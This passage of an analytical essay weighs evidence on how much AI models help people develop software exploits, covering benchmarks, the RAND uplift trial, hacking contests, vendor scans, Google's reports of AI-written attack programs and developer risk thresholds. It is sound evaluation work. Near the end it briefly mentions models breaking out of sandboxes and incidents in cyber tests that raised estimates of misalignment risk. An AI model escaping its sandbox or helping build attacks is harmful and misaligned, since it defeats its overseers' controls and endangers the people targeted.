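How much recall matters also depends on the baseline. Models from different companies probably learn from much of the same public writing about security. The techniques a new model recalls could therefore help a novice far more than a search engine would, but add little to what an older model already offers.

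### Which kinds of recall weaken the claim?

When a model passes a test by recalling training data, the pass is weaker evidence of uplift if the attacker could have obtained and used the same material in time without the model. The clearest case is a memorised exploit that anyone can download and run unchanged. Passing by reproducing such an exploit shows almost no uplift for that flaw and is little evidence of how the model would do on other flaws.

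If the exploit needs adapting, recall only partly weakens the claim. An attacker who could have adapted the exploit alone saves some time, but one who couldn't may gain a working attack. Passing the test is also some evidence of skill if the model did the adapting itself.

A model that reproduces a general technique from its training data still gives real uplift to an attacker who couldn't have applied the technique without help. The model can also reuse the technique on new flaws, although this may work less well on software with an unfamiliar design.

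A model might also have memorized an exploit that the attacker can't find, such as one from a private training environment or a web page that no longer exists. Even if the model copied every line, the uplift for the flaw it exploits would be real, but passing the test this way would be poor evidence of how well the model would exploit other flaws.

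## Do people with AI access build more exploits?

A randomised trial can measure uplift, which a test of the model alone can't. Researchers recruit people, give a random half of them access to AI, set everyone the same tasks and compare the two groups' success rates. The difference is an estimate of the average uplift.

People learn about a target the first time they attack it, so researchers can't fairly test the same person on it both with and without AI and have to compare different people. If they randomly assign a large number of people to work with or without AI, skill, patience and free time balance out on average between the two groups, and researchers can attribute a clear difference in results to the AI. If people chose whether to use AI, the more skilled ones might choose it more often, and the difference would partly reflect their skill.

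A trial also counts everyone who received access, including people who asked bad questions or stopped using the model after an hour. In a benchmark, the testers write the prompt, so a user's mistakes can't lower the score.

### The RAND trial

AISI commissioned the research institute RAND to run such a trial with less skilled attackers in mind. Aguirre and colleagues ran it with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants had eight hours, and half of them could use AI models as chatbots. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks formed three attack chains, each a series of questions that led participants through a complete attack. They covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws.

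The differences in completed chains were generally not statistically significant, so they could plausibly be due to chance. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. The models gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, but did not improve their work evenly across the whole attack. This help has limited value for exploit development because the hardest steps come late.

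Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed, which can bias it despite random assignment. If AI enabled some slow beginners to finish who would otherwise have given up, their long times would count only in the AI group, so the real gain in speed may be larger than measured.

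### What could the trial have detected?

An insignificant result can mean that AI made no difference or that the trial was too small to find one. A rough calculation, which is the author's and not RAND's, gives the smallest difference that a trial of a given size will find reliably:

smallest difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of people in each group and p is their typical success rate. The 2.8 combines the usual 5 per cent significance threshold with an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference. The table assumes that p is near 50 per cent and everyone attempted the chain.

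| Who is compared | People in each group | Smallest difference found reliably |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 78 | 22 points |
| Half of the participants | 39 | 32 points |
| A third of the participants | 26 | 39 points |

The trial was therefore too small to confirm an 18-point gain among novices. If novices made up half of the participants, the 95 per cent interval around that gain would run from about −4 to +40 points, which covers everything from slight harm to a very large benefit. Reliably detecting an 18-point effect would take about 240 novices, and detecting a 5-point effect would take more than 3,000 technical participants.

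It is even harder to show that novices gain more than technical participants. The two groups' gains differ by 13 points, but each gain is itself an uncertain difference, and a trial would need roughly 1,900 people to detect the gap reliably. Aguirre and colleagues call their evidence on this point limited, and on these figures it is very weak.

The harder chains are more informative, because chance produces smaller differences when nearly everyone fails. If nobody without AI finished a chain, six successes among the 78 people with AI (8 per cent) would have been statistically significant. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that chatbots from 2025 didn't enable many people of this skill level to complete a difficult attack in eight hours. It is much weaker evidence about partial help, because a participant whom AI helped advance from the first step to the second-last would still count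 as a failure.

### Did the models fail, or the people using them?

People using AI can fail because the model lacks the necessary knowledge or because they can't get it to apply the knowledge it has. Researchers can separate these causes by also running the same model alone on the same tasks. RAND's later test with agents used newer models, so it doesn't provide this comparison.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) covers a 24-hour hacking contest at a university, with 17 previously unpublished puzzles. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study and could use a chat assistant that ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 or Haiku 3.5. The researchers also ran the three models as agents on the same puzzles. They had no control group without AI, so they couldn't measure uplift, but they could compare people who had AI with AI alone.

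The best agent, using Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points in about four hours of running time, for less than $100. That would have put it second among the human teams. With Opus 4.1, one of the models in the RAND trial, the same agent scored 4,300 points and would have come fifth. Most human teams did worse, although many of the contestants could use the same models.

These are the best results from 12 combinations of agent program and model, with up to three attempts per puzzle for each agent. On average across the four agent programs, Opus 4.1 solved 35 per cent of the puzzles and Sonnet 4.5 49 per cent. Even so, a model working alone can do better than most people who have access to it, so a benchmark score can overstate what people achieve with a model.

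The chat logs help explain why. Before the contest, most participants said they wanted to understand the model's commands before running them. But they typically ran a command and returned the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1 per cent of suggestions. They were slowly relaying commands and output between the model and the computer, which an agent doesn't need a person to do. Their most common request was the text of the puzzle with an instruction to solve it.

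Knowing how to use AI made a large difference. Participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62 per cent of the tasks they gave the assistant, compared with 27 per cent for those with less. Some participants who knew a lot about AI but little about hacking scored well. But participants reported their own expertise, and those with more AI experience may have differed in other ways, such as general skill with computers.

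One contestant with no experience in any of the subjects kept asking the assistant to explain things, then used the answers to give it better tasks. This person solved several puzzles and came second among the complete beginners. Others kept resending the same request in the hope of a better answer and succeeded less often than novices overall.

The RAND trial may therefore have measured how well participants used chatbots more than the models' hacking ability. But the two studies used different tasks, so the contest can't show that Opus 4.1 would have completed RAND's harder chains as an agent.

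In RAND's follow-up, Sperisen and colleagues gave Claude Code simple prompts that required no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process got stuck. All the challenges together cost less than $20. The agents may look slightly more efficient than they were, because one model saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target. It is plausible that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same, but this conclusion is based on how the researchers prompted the agent, since no novices took part.

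### Refusals affect people more than agents

In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer. Of those, 40 per cent (about 16 people, or a fifth of everyone with AI) needed three or more follow-up messages. Aguirre and colleagues say that this made participants less efficient.

A benchmark can easily miss the effect of refusals. In OpenAI's cyber tests, o3 rarely refused. Tang and colleagues also found that their agents didn't have the trouble with refusals that contestants using the same models complained about. Contestants with little AI experience received 91 per cent of the refusals. One of them had asked for a target's social security number without giving any context.

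Refusals therefore seem to mostly affect the people who might gain most from AI, which would lower the uplift a trial measures for novices.

### What do experts gain?

Experts are harder to recruit, and no published trial appears to have given professional exploit developers a set of flaws and counted their working exploits. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) is the closest randomised study. It covers reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Exploit developers often must do this before they can attack closed-source software such as Windows.

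The study had 24 novices and 24 experts. Each person examined two programs of similar difficulty, using AI for one of them, chosen at random. This design needs fewer people than the RAND trial because each person is tested both with and without AI. The models were from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants wrote down how to obtain a secret from each program, and two researchers scored the explanations out of eight.

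Novices earned an average of 0.07 marks per minute with AI and 0.04 without, a gain of 98 per cent based on the unrounded rates. With AI, their rate was not measurably different from that of the experts, whose rate hardly changed. Elsewhere, the paper gives the novices' rate without AI as 0.06, which would leave only a small gain. But the scores reported beside that figure match averages over both conditions, so the figure is probably mislabelled.

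The measure divides marks by time, so a novice who stopped sooner with the same understanding would also score higher. Stopping sooner may not help an attacker, because a partial exploit is often useless, however quickly someone writes it.

AI changed where the experts spent their time without making them faster overall. They got through several standard algorithms more than twice as quickly with AI, but spent longer on code unique to the program. Most of the difficulty in exploiting a new flaw lies in this program-specific code.

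AI also misled three participants, who reported a buffer overflow (the kind of flaw in the library kiosk) that the model had suggested but that did not exist. They spent more than three times the average time on the parts of the program the model had pointed to. Participants weren't allowed to run the programs, so they couldn't test the suggestion. Exploit developers can, and modern agents run such tests themselves, so false alarms should now waste less time than they did in this study.

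### Contests in which people choose AI

Hacking contests involve far more people than any trial, but the teams choose whether to use AI. In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a three-day contest with 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight with 958 human-only teams.

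About 73 per cent of the AI teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46 per cent of the human teams. Overall, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams, but among the top 5 per cent of teams the ratio was 1.69.

Some of the overall advantage probably comes from AI teams being more committed. A group of friends who open one challenge and leave counts as a human team, while an AI team has at least made the effort to set up an agent. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* apparently puts the advantage at only 70 per cent among teams that completed a challenge.

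Among the best teams, AI mostly saved time. Hack The Box says elite teams with AI were 4.1 times faster. For teams in general, Hack The Box reports that AI made them 1.4 times faster, but Help Net Security says AI teams were slightly slower on average. AI teams had the smallest advantage in solving programming puzzles and reverse engineering challenges, where the best teams in the two groups were almost equal. According to ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026), the strongest human team completed all 36 challenges and the strongest AI team completed 32.

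Later figures from Hack The Box show why such comparisons can mislead. AI agents made up 2.7 per cent of registered accounts, but 68 per cent of the top 25 teams had one. AI may have helped these teams reach the top, or strong teams may be quicker to adopt new tools. The number of teams completing every challenge rose from two in 2024 to 15 in 2026, but Hack The Box says better preparation and reusable tools could also explain the rise. It says its findings do not establish that AI improved teams' performance.

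Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analysed six years of data from a student contest run by Carnegie Mellon University. By 2026, the median time to a participant's first solution of a hard challenge had fallen to five minutes. The full white paper, CyLab's *Skill or Shortcut*, identifies AI as the most plausible main cause. That is probably right, given how sudden the change was, but some contestants had used agents to attack the contest systems autonomously, so their results measure the agent at least as much as the student.

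A much smaller study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), followed one novice who used an AI hacking agent for almost a year and compared this person with 29 earlier contestants. It can describe in detail how a beginner learns to work with an agent, but it can't estimate an average effect from one person.

### Is the RAND estimate too low or too high?

The trial's estimates are probably too low for an attacker in late 2026, mainly because models have improved since the trial. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can do was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If that pace has held since August 2025, the newest models can do tasks about ten times as long as the trial's models could. In December 2026, Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* reported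 that two OpenAI models had completed AISI's hardest simulation of an attack on a company network.

The volunteers also had one working day, and those with AI used ordinary chatbots, with no fine-tuning and no scaffold built for hacking. A criminal can spend weeks learning which requests work. The volunteers had no comparable reason to persist, and some may have stopped using AI after a few refusals.

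Other features of the trial could have made AI look more useful than it would be in a real attack. The questions divided each attack into steps, so participants didn't have to plan it themselves. Nobody was defending the targets, and Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future tests include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Participants also knew whether they had AI. Some of those without it may have given up out of disappointment sooner than a real attacker would, which would increase the measured difference.

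Defenders can gain from AI as well. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025), a study of 58 people, found that AI reduced false alarms about phishing emails and helped people miss fewer network intrusions. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a planned controlled study of people repairing flaws, which will test the hypothesis that AI makes repairs faster but less secure.

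An earlier trial, reported in *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), also found no clear uplift for attackers. People using Meta's Llama 3 405B and people using search engines showed no significant difference in how many attacks they completed. The model also made limited progress when it worked alone, so the trial's results matched those of the automated tests. Results from trials and automated tests matched less closely for 2025 models. In March 2025, months before the RAND trial began, Anthropic entered Claude in a contest aimed at high-school students, where it solved 32 of 41 challenges and came 297th out of 10,460 teams.

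Two biology trials suggest that the type of task matters too. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on biology tasks done at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found that 5.2 per cent of novices with AI completed the main set of tasks in a laboratory, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. Exploit development needs no laboratory skills, so its results should be closer to those of the first trial. But it also takes a long series of correct steps, which the RAND participants struggled with.

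A new trial with 2026 agents could be much smaller than RAND's. If 5 per cent of novices can complete one of the harder chains alone and 80 per cent can with an agent, a trial with eight novices in each group would give a significant result almost nine times out of ten, by the author's calculation. If the effect is as large as RAND's follow-up suggests, a trial of that size could confirm it in one working day. Nobody appears to have published such a trial.

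## Do test results carry over to real software and real attacks?

Benchmarks and trials use practice targets, but defenders have tried the same models on their own products, and investigators have studied real break-ins. Nobody controls the conditions in these cases, so it is harder to tell how much the AI contributed to the result.

### From a working exploit to an attack

Lee and Brumley say that ExploitBench does not test a complete attack. An exploit can pass by renaming a thread, but an attacker wants code that steals something, keeps its access afterwards and avoids detection. A real victim's browser may also run a different version of V8, or have its memory arranged differently when the attack begins, and the exploit may then only crash a tab.

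Some of this work takes an experienced group little extra effort, since it can reuse its password-stealing code with the next exploit. Not knowing which software version a machine runs is a serious obstacle for an attacker who has to get into that particular machine, but much less of one for an attacker who targets thousands. If an exploit works on one machine in ten, an attacker who tries it on 10,000 still gets into about 1,000.

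Testers also choose the target and tell the model that it has a flaw. In real products, many flaws are in code that no outsider can reach, and Cloudflare calls checking for this the most important stage of its search. This matters less for ExploitBench, because any web page can send JavaScript to V8. But Lee and Brumley describe ExploitGym's ordinary programs as fuzz-harness targets, where input goes through a small program written for automatic bug-hunting. A success there may depend on an entry point that the finished product doesn't have.

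Most tests have no defenders either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks and concluded that it can exploit systems with weak security. It left networks with active monitoring and live response to future work. Sanabria objects that such tests also leave out the cost, and thinks even a five-figure bill might deter attackers. This objection is weaker for exploit development, since Mythos Preview's Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each.

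Because of these omissions, a test score usually overstates how often an attack would succeed, but what the tests leave out doesn't always stop a capable model. The agent that broke into Hugging Face chose its own target and found its own way in. One break-in can't establish a success rate, but it shows that a model can do the parts of an attack that ExploitGym doesn't test.

### What defenders have found in their own software

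In its June 2026 review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview, Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber tests, mostly of exploit development, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. This is good evidence of a jump in test performance, but an index built from test scores can't show that the skill carries over to real attacks.

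The review also helps clarify how many ExploitGym tasks can be solved. The ExploitGym team told Epoch AI that 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws probably allow code execution with the defences off. On that estimate, Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be 25 to 29 per cent of the solvable tasks, compared with 17 per cent of all tasks.

Evidence on finding flaws comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Epoch AI doubts that the model alone explains this, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits. The total depends on two things:

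flaws found = flaws found per dollar × dollars spent

For example, if spending rose tenfold and the number of flaws found per dollar fell to about a third, the total found could still more than triple.

Cloudflare's experience is more informative about exploits. It used Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. The model combined minor bugs, which would normally have sat in a backlog, into one serious exploit. It wrote code to test its idea, ran it, and revised the idea when the code failed. Other models usually left such exploits unfinished, as they did on ExploitBench. This is the closest match between test results and field experience. However, Cloudflare gives no counts, and it had the full source code, which many attackers lack.

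The best-known evidence on the other side comes from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reported that a scan with Mythos produced five supposed security flaws. His team confirmed one, of low severity, and found that three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. He concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". According to his text as reposted on bubbles.town, he never received the access to the model he was promised, and he accepted an offer from someone else. A different set-up might have found more flaws.

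curl had more flaws left to find than that result suggests. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, wrote in November that Anthropic's scanning service had sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. By then they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 from all sources. Some of these came before the May scan or from newer code, but one scan of one program is clearly a poor measure of what AI can find.

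Neither scan tested exploit development, because nobody asked the model to take over a machine through curl. A model can be excellent at exploiting flaws and still find few in a program that people and other AI tools have already searched. The curl results therefore don't contradict the ExploitBench scores, but they show that a model with a high exploit score won't necessarily find serious new flaws to exploit.

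CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* notes that Anthropic reported zero-day exploits for every major operating system and browser, including some that chained several flaws together. This is still the strongest claim about current software. The exploits targeted real products, but Anthropic chose which successes to describe.

Garrity (2026), writing for the security company VulnCheck in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, is more sceptical and considers the danger overhyped on the evidence so far. Anthropic had announced 23,019 findings from its vulnerability work. Garrity could trace only 126 of them to entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, and attackers had exploited just one of those.

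His figures are a fair reason to doubt that all 23,019 findings are important flaws, but they are weak evidence about exploit development. Publication takes time, and attackers have little chance to use a flaw that the software's maker fixes before anyone else hears of it. The low number of attacks may therefore reflect defenders' success in finding dangerous flaws first, and doesn't show that those flaws were hard to exploit.

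### Attackers who build exploits with AI

Reports of AI in cybercrime often concern phishing emails or reconnaissance, so they provide little evidence about exploits. A more relevant case is from May 2026, when Google reported the first known zero-day exploit that attackers had developed with AI (Rowe, 2026, *Google Reports a First*).

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) describes the second case. Google found an exposed server with an attack program called exploit_agent. According to Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, the program compared software before and after each security patch, identified what the patch had fixed, and wrote and ran an exploit, all without human involvement. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

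This is nearly the same task that Xiao and colleagues gave their models with Windows patches, so tests that supply a patch resemble something attackers now attempt. The operator ran the models on machines they controlled, so tests of open-weight models are more relevant to this kind of attacker than tests of a filtered product.

But the targets were much easier than those in the tests. Exploiting a website flaw seldom requires the long chain of primitives that exploiting V8 does. Business Standard also says that other attack programs in Google's report find relatively simple flaws. One of them, CAIRN, was used in intrusions against organisations including some in the US aerospace sector, according to Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026). Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that Google did not describe any of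 this as full autonomy at every stage of an attack.

A server like this is good evidence of what an attacker is trying to do, but it can't establish uplift, because nobody knows what the operator could have done without AI. The known cases are also a biased sample and only a minimum count. Google found exploit_agent because somebody had left the server exposed, and a more careful group might leave no sign that a model wrote its exploit.

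In May, the technology chief of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said organisations had three to five months before AI-driven exploits would start to become the norm, R&D World reported. That period ended in October. In mid-September Sanabria had seen little evidence that AI-made zero-days were becoming the norm, and in November Google was still describing full automation of discovery and exploitation as a first. The forecast looks too early for zero-days. It is harder to judge for N-days, because an exploit for a known flaw may look the same whether a person or an AI wrote it.

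### Why a share of 1.4 per cent settles little

By November 2026, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 new flaws since January, over twice as many as in the whole of 2025. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that the share exploited by attackers had stayed near 1.4 per cent. One might conclude that AI has filled the catalogue with flaws without helping attackers much. But

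flaws exploited = share exploited × flaws recorded

so if the number recorded doubles and the share stays the same, attackers are exploiting twice as many flaws.

VulnCheck's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited shows this happening. The company added 884 flaws in 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026), 495 in the first half of 2026 (Garrity), and 1,363 by the time of Clubic's article. The last row of the table is calculated by subtraction and assumes that the count ran to mid-November.

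| Period | Flaws recorded | Newly listed as exploited | Per month | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | under 50,000 | 884 | 74 | over 1.7% |
| January to June 2026 | about 35,000 | 495 | 83 | 1.4% |
| July to mid-November 2026 | about 65,000 | 868 | about 190 | 1.3% |

The monthly number of newly exploited flaws more than doubled after June, while the share hardly changed. Garrity judged the effect of AI "real but modest" based on the first half of the year, before most of this increase.

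The increase may not be entirely real. Zero Day Clock, a website that combines several such lists, including VulnCheck's, counted only 674 newly listed flaws in the first eight months of 2026. If the two counts are comparable, about half of the year's total appeared after August. A jump that sudden could come partly from better monitoring or from older cases being added in a batch.

The number of recorded flaws is no more reliable. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which is one reason Zero Day Clock does not divide one count by the other. VulnCheck and GitHub have also added old records, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). When defenders use AI to find thousands of trivial flaws, the share of flaws that are exploited falls even if attackers behave as before.

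The share also depends on how it is calculated. VulnCheck takes the number of flaws, of any age, that attackers started exploiting in a period and divides it by the number published in that period. Google's researchers looked only at flaws disclosed in 2026 and found that attackers had exploited 0.23 per cent of them, about a sixth of VulnCheck's figure. Both methods count a flaw that attackers use once the same as one they use against a hundred thousand machines.

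Google's totals are a better clue. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Attackers used an average of 11 zero-days a month in 2026, up from eight in 2025. If these figures come from the same count, subtracting the zero-days leaves about 53 N-days in the eight months of 2026, or 6.6 a month, and 31 in all of 2025, or 2.6 a month.

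Exploit-development tests mostly measure N-day exploitation, so this rise is consistent with the rising scores. Google's researchers raise the possibility that attackers are using AI to turn patches and public descriptions into exploits. But monthly disclosures doubled between January and August, and having many more N-days to choose from could by itself have raised the number exploited. The lists record which flaws attackers used, but not how they wrote the exploits.

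### Are attackers getting faster?

If AI shortens exploit development from weeks to hours, attacks should begin sooner after a flaw becomes public. Garrity found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, and Clubic says it has fallen further since the summer.

The median can shorten without attackers working any faster if more flaws have been published recently. Suppose attackers choose at random from all the flaws published in the last two years. If twice as many flaws come out in the latest six months, the typical flaw they choose will be newer. Garrity's other figures fit this explanation fairly well. About 200 flaws went from publication to exploitation within 31 days, much the same as in 2024 and 2025. The proportion exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 per cent.

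*71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026. Rapid7's 71 per cent share within one week and VulnCheck's median of 80 days can't both describe the same flaws in the same period. Much of the difference may come from which flaws each company counts, because VulnCheck includes flaws that attackers first exploit years after publication. The periods also differ, and exploitation may have sped up between them.

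Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw within days or even hours of its disclosure. An AI agent working for defenders found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Attackers were using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it within a week. In a case that Clubic describes, the first attempted attack came one hour and 40 minutes after the flaws were published. But one of those flaws let an attacker take over the device with a single request and no password, so an attack that fast needed little or no exploit development.

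Ryan Dewhurst, who runs the exploitation-tracking company KEVIntel, says in a Help Net Security interview, *200 new CVEs a day and no realistic way to patch them* (2026), that attackers use AI to work backwards from patches and build exploits in record time. He also says that a frequent source of noise that looks like real exploitation is people asking a model for a proof of concept from a few public details. Some of the apparent speed may therefore come from code that doesn't work.

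The number of exploits published online is an even worse guide. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, writes that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public proofs of concept and write-ups by mid-August, 87 per cent of the total for 2025. AI accounted for much of the growth. Fakes were common for well-known flaws, but the usual reason for rejecting a code repository was that it contained no exploit.

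### What attackers exploit

Many attacks require none of the skills at the top of ExploitBench's ladder. A third of the flaws that VulnCheck listed in the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and most of those were in WordPress plugins. On VulnCheck's decoy computers, attempts to steal passwords and keys rose from about 1 per cent of exploitation in January to between 25 and 35 per cent in September and October, according to Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026). In many of these attacks, the attacker tricks a server into revealing a file without running any code on it.

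For such attacks, a model that makes no progress on V8 may be as useful as Mythos Preview. It would help mostly by scanning more servers and trying each new flaw sooner, which exploit-development tests don't measure. The number of website attacks, whether it rises sharply or stays low, would therefore be weak evidence for or against the ExploitBench scores.

The skill that ExploitBench measures matters most to groups that attack browsers, phones and operating systems. These groups have good reason to use an exploit on only a few chosen victims, since wider use makes it more likely that somebody will notice and patch the flaw. Each such flaw adds at most one to VulnCheck's yearly total of more than a thousand, and nothing if nobody detects the attack. AI could therefore double the number of working browser exploits these groups have without visibly changing VulnCheck's figures.

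## How do developers and governments turn the scores into judgements of risk?

Developers can use test scores to decide how to release a model, but they can't use attack statistics, because attackers haven't used the model yet. Someone still has to choose what score is too high and what to do about a model that reaches it.

Cheng and colleagues write that Mythos Preview's ability to build primitives and combine them into complete attacks was a main reason Anthropic restricted its release through Project Glasswing. No public exploit test was hard enough for the model at the time, so Anthropic had it search for zero-days and exploit them. The ExploitBench and ExploitGym results later supported the decision. A rule based on a fixed score would not have helped, because the tests that could separate Mythos Preview from weaker models weren't available yet.

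### Which costs does AI reduce?

Rodriguez and colleagues proposed in 2025 that testers should judge a model by how much cheaper it makes an attack. Analysts first collect typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and zero-day attacks, guided by more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then identify the stages of each kind of attack that cost attackers the most, and design tests that measure how far a model reduces those costs. Finally, they combine the results into one "cost differential score", which may give more weight to common or serious attacks.

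The framework lists exploit development as one of the bottlenecks in a zero-day attack. The attacker needs an exploit that works reliably on different systems and is hard to detect. To test this stage, the framework would compare how long a person takes with the model and with ordinary tools. It would also record how often the exploit works, how much skill the prompts require, and how easily the model can repeat the job on other targets. ExploitGym provides success rates and costs per run, but no human baseline.

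Suppose a zero-day attack takes 100 days of expert work, 20 of them spent on the exploit, and AI cuts those 20 days to five. The whole attack now takes 85 days. If a stage makes up a share s of the total cost and AI makes it r times cheaper, then

remaining cost = 1 − s + s / r

as a fraction of the original. With s at 0.2, even a free exploit would leave 80 per cent of the cost. An N-day attacker doesn't have to find the flaw, so the whole attack might take 40 days, with the same 20 spent on the exploit. The same model would then cut the total to 25 days, a saving of 37.5 per cent instead of 15.

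This sum can badly understate the effect on a group that lacks only an exploit, because help with this one stage makes the whole attack possible. A weighted average can similarly hide a large change at one bottleneck among small changes elsewhere. Reporting the cost of each stage separately, as the framework's second step does, would be safer.

Rodriguez and colleagues tried the framework on Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 new challenges. The model solved 12, none of them in the hardest group. It solved 40 per cent of the challenges that tested staying hidden, but only about 6 per cent of those that tested exploiting flaws. They concluded that the model couldn't give significant help with high-impact attacks.

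That conclusion is weak evidence about current models, and the model could run only 30 commands per attempt. But the comparison between stages is a good argument against judging cyber risk from exploit tests alone. A success rate also doesn't measure cost, and it depends on whether one counts challenges or attempts. The model solved 24 per cent of the challenges at least once but succeeded in only 16 per cent of its attempts.

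### Are the thresholds about capability or uplift?

Developers also publish safety policies with thresholds, levels of danger at which they promise stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model could do this, for example, by automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. The "Critical" level includes models that can develop zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help.

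OpenAI's levels mostly describe capabilities, although the phrase "removes existing bottlenecks" implies a comparison with what attackers could do before. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework defined one of its cyber thresholds in terms of uplift, which a model reached if it helped enough with high-impact attacks to cut their overall cost by a factor of ten or more. By the formula above, a model that helped only with exploit development could reach that threshold only if exploit development made up at least 90 per cent of the cost, so even a perfect score on ExploitGym might not be enough to show that a model had reached it. In a September 2025 version, the company replaced the factor of ten with a broader test of whether the uplift would lead to additional severe harm.

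Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy named cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no formal threshold for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 still reports cyber results separately from the biological, AI-research and alignment risks that the company assesses under that policy.

A test of the model alone can check a capability threshold more easily than an uplift threshold. High scores on ExploitGym with the defences on would be fairly direct evidence that a model can automate exploitation, but not that it can automate the discovery of vulnerabilities, which OpenAI's "High" level also mentions. An uplift threshold is closer to what people fear, but checking it properly requires trials with people, which are rare.

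Both kinds of threshold leave a lot to judgement, such as what counts as "reasonably" well defended. OpenAI has not published the criteria for "High" capability that METR requested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Anthropic's decisions on whether a slightly better model crosses a threshold "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well. He was writing about the risks covered by the Responsible Scaling Policy, and he wanted to know what number would have triggered the next biology threshold. His objection is at least as strong for cyber risk if a company has no formal threshold for it.

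### From scores to safeguards

High scores have led Anthropic to strengthen its filters and restrict who can avoid them. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A test with the filters off would therefore give both the same score, even though they offer an ordinary attacker very different help. When Fable blocks a cyber request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

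Opus 5.5 shows how much this approach relies on filters. On every cyber test in its system card, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users could access directly. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with filters that it considers about as robust as those on Fable 5.1, and with a temporarily wider safety margin. It also reports no sign that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities. An exploit test can help a company decide how strong its filters need to be, but the safety of the release depends on whether those filters withstand attempts to bypass them.

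Anthropic has also changed a risk judgement because of what happened during tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because Anthropic was less certain after companies disclosed incidents involving models' behaviour in cyber tests.

### What do developers disclose?

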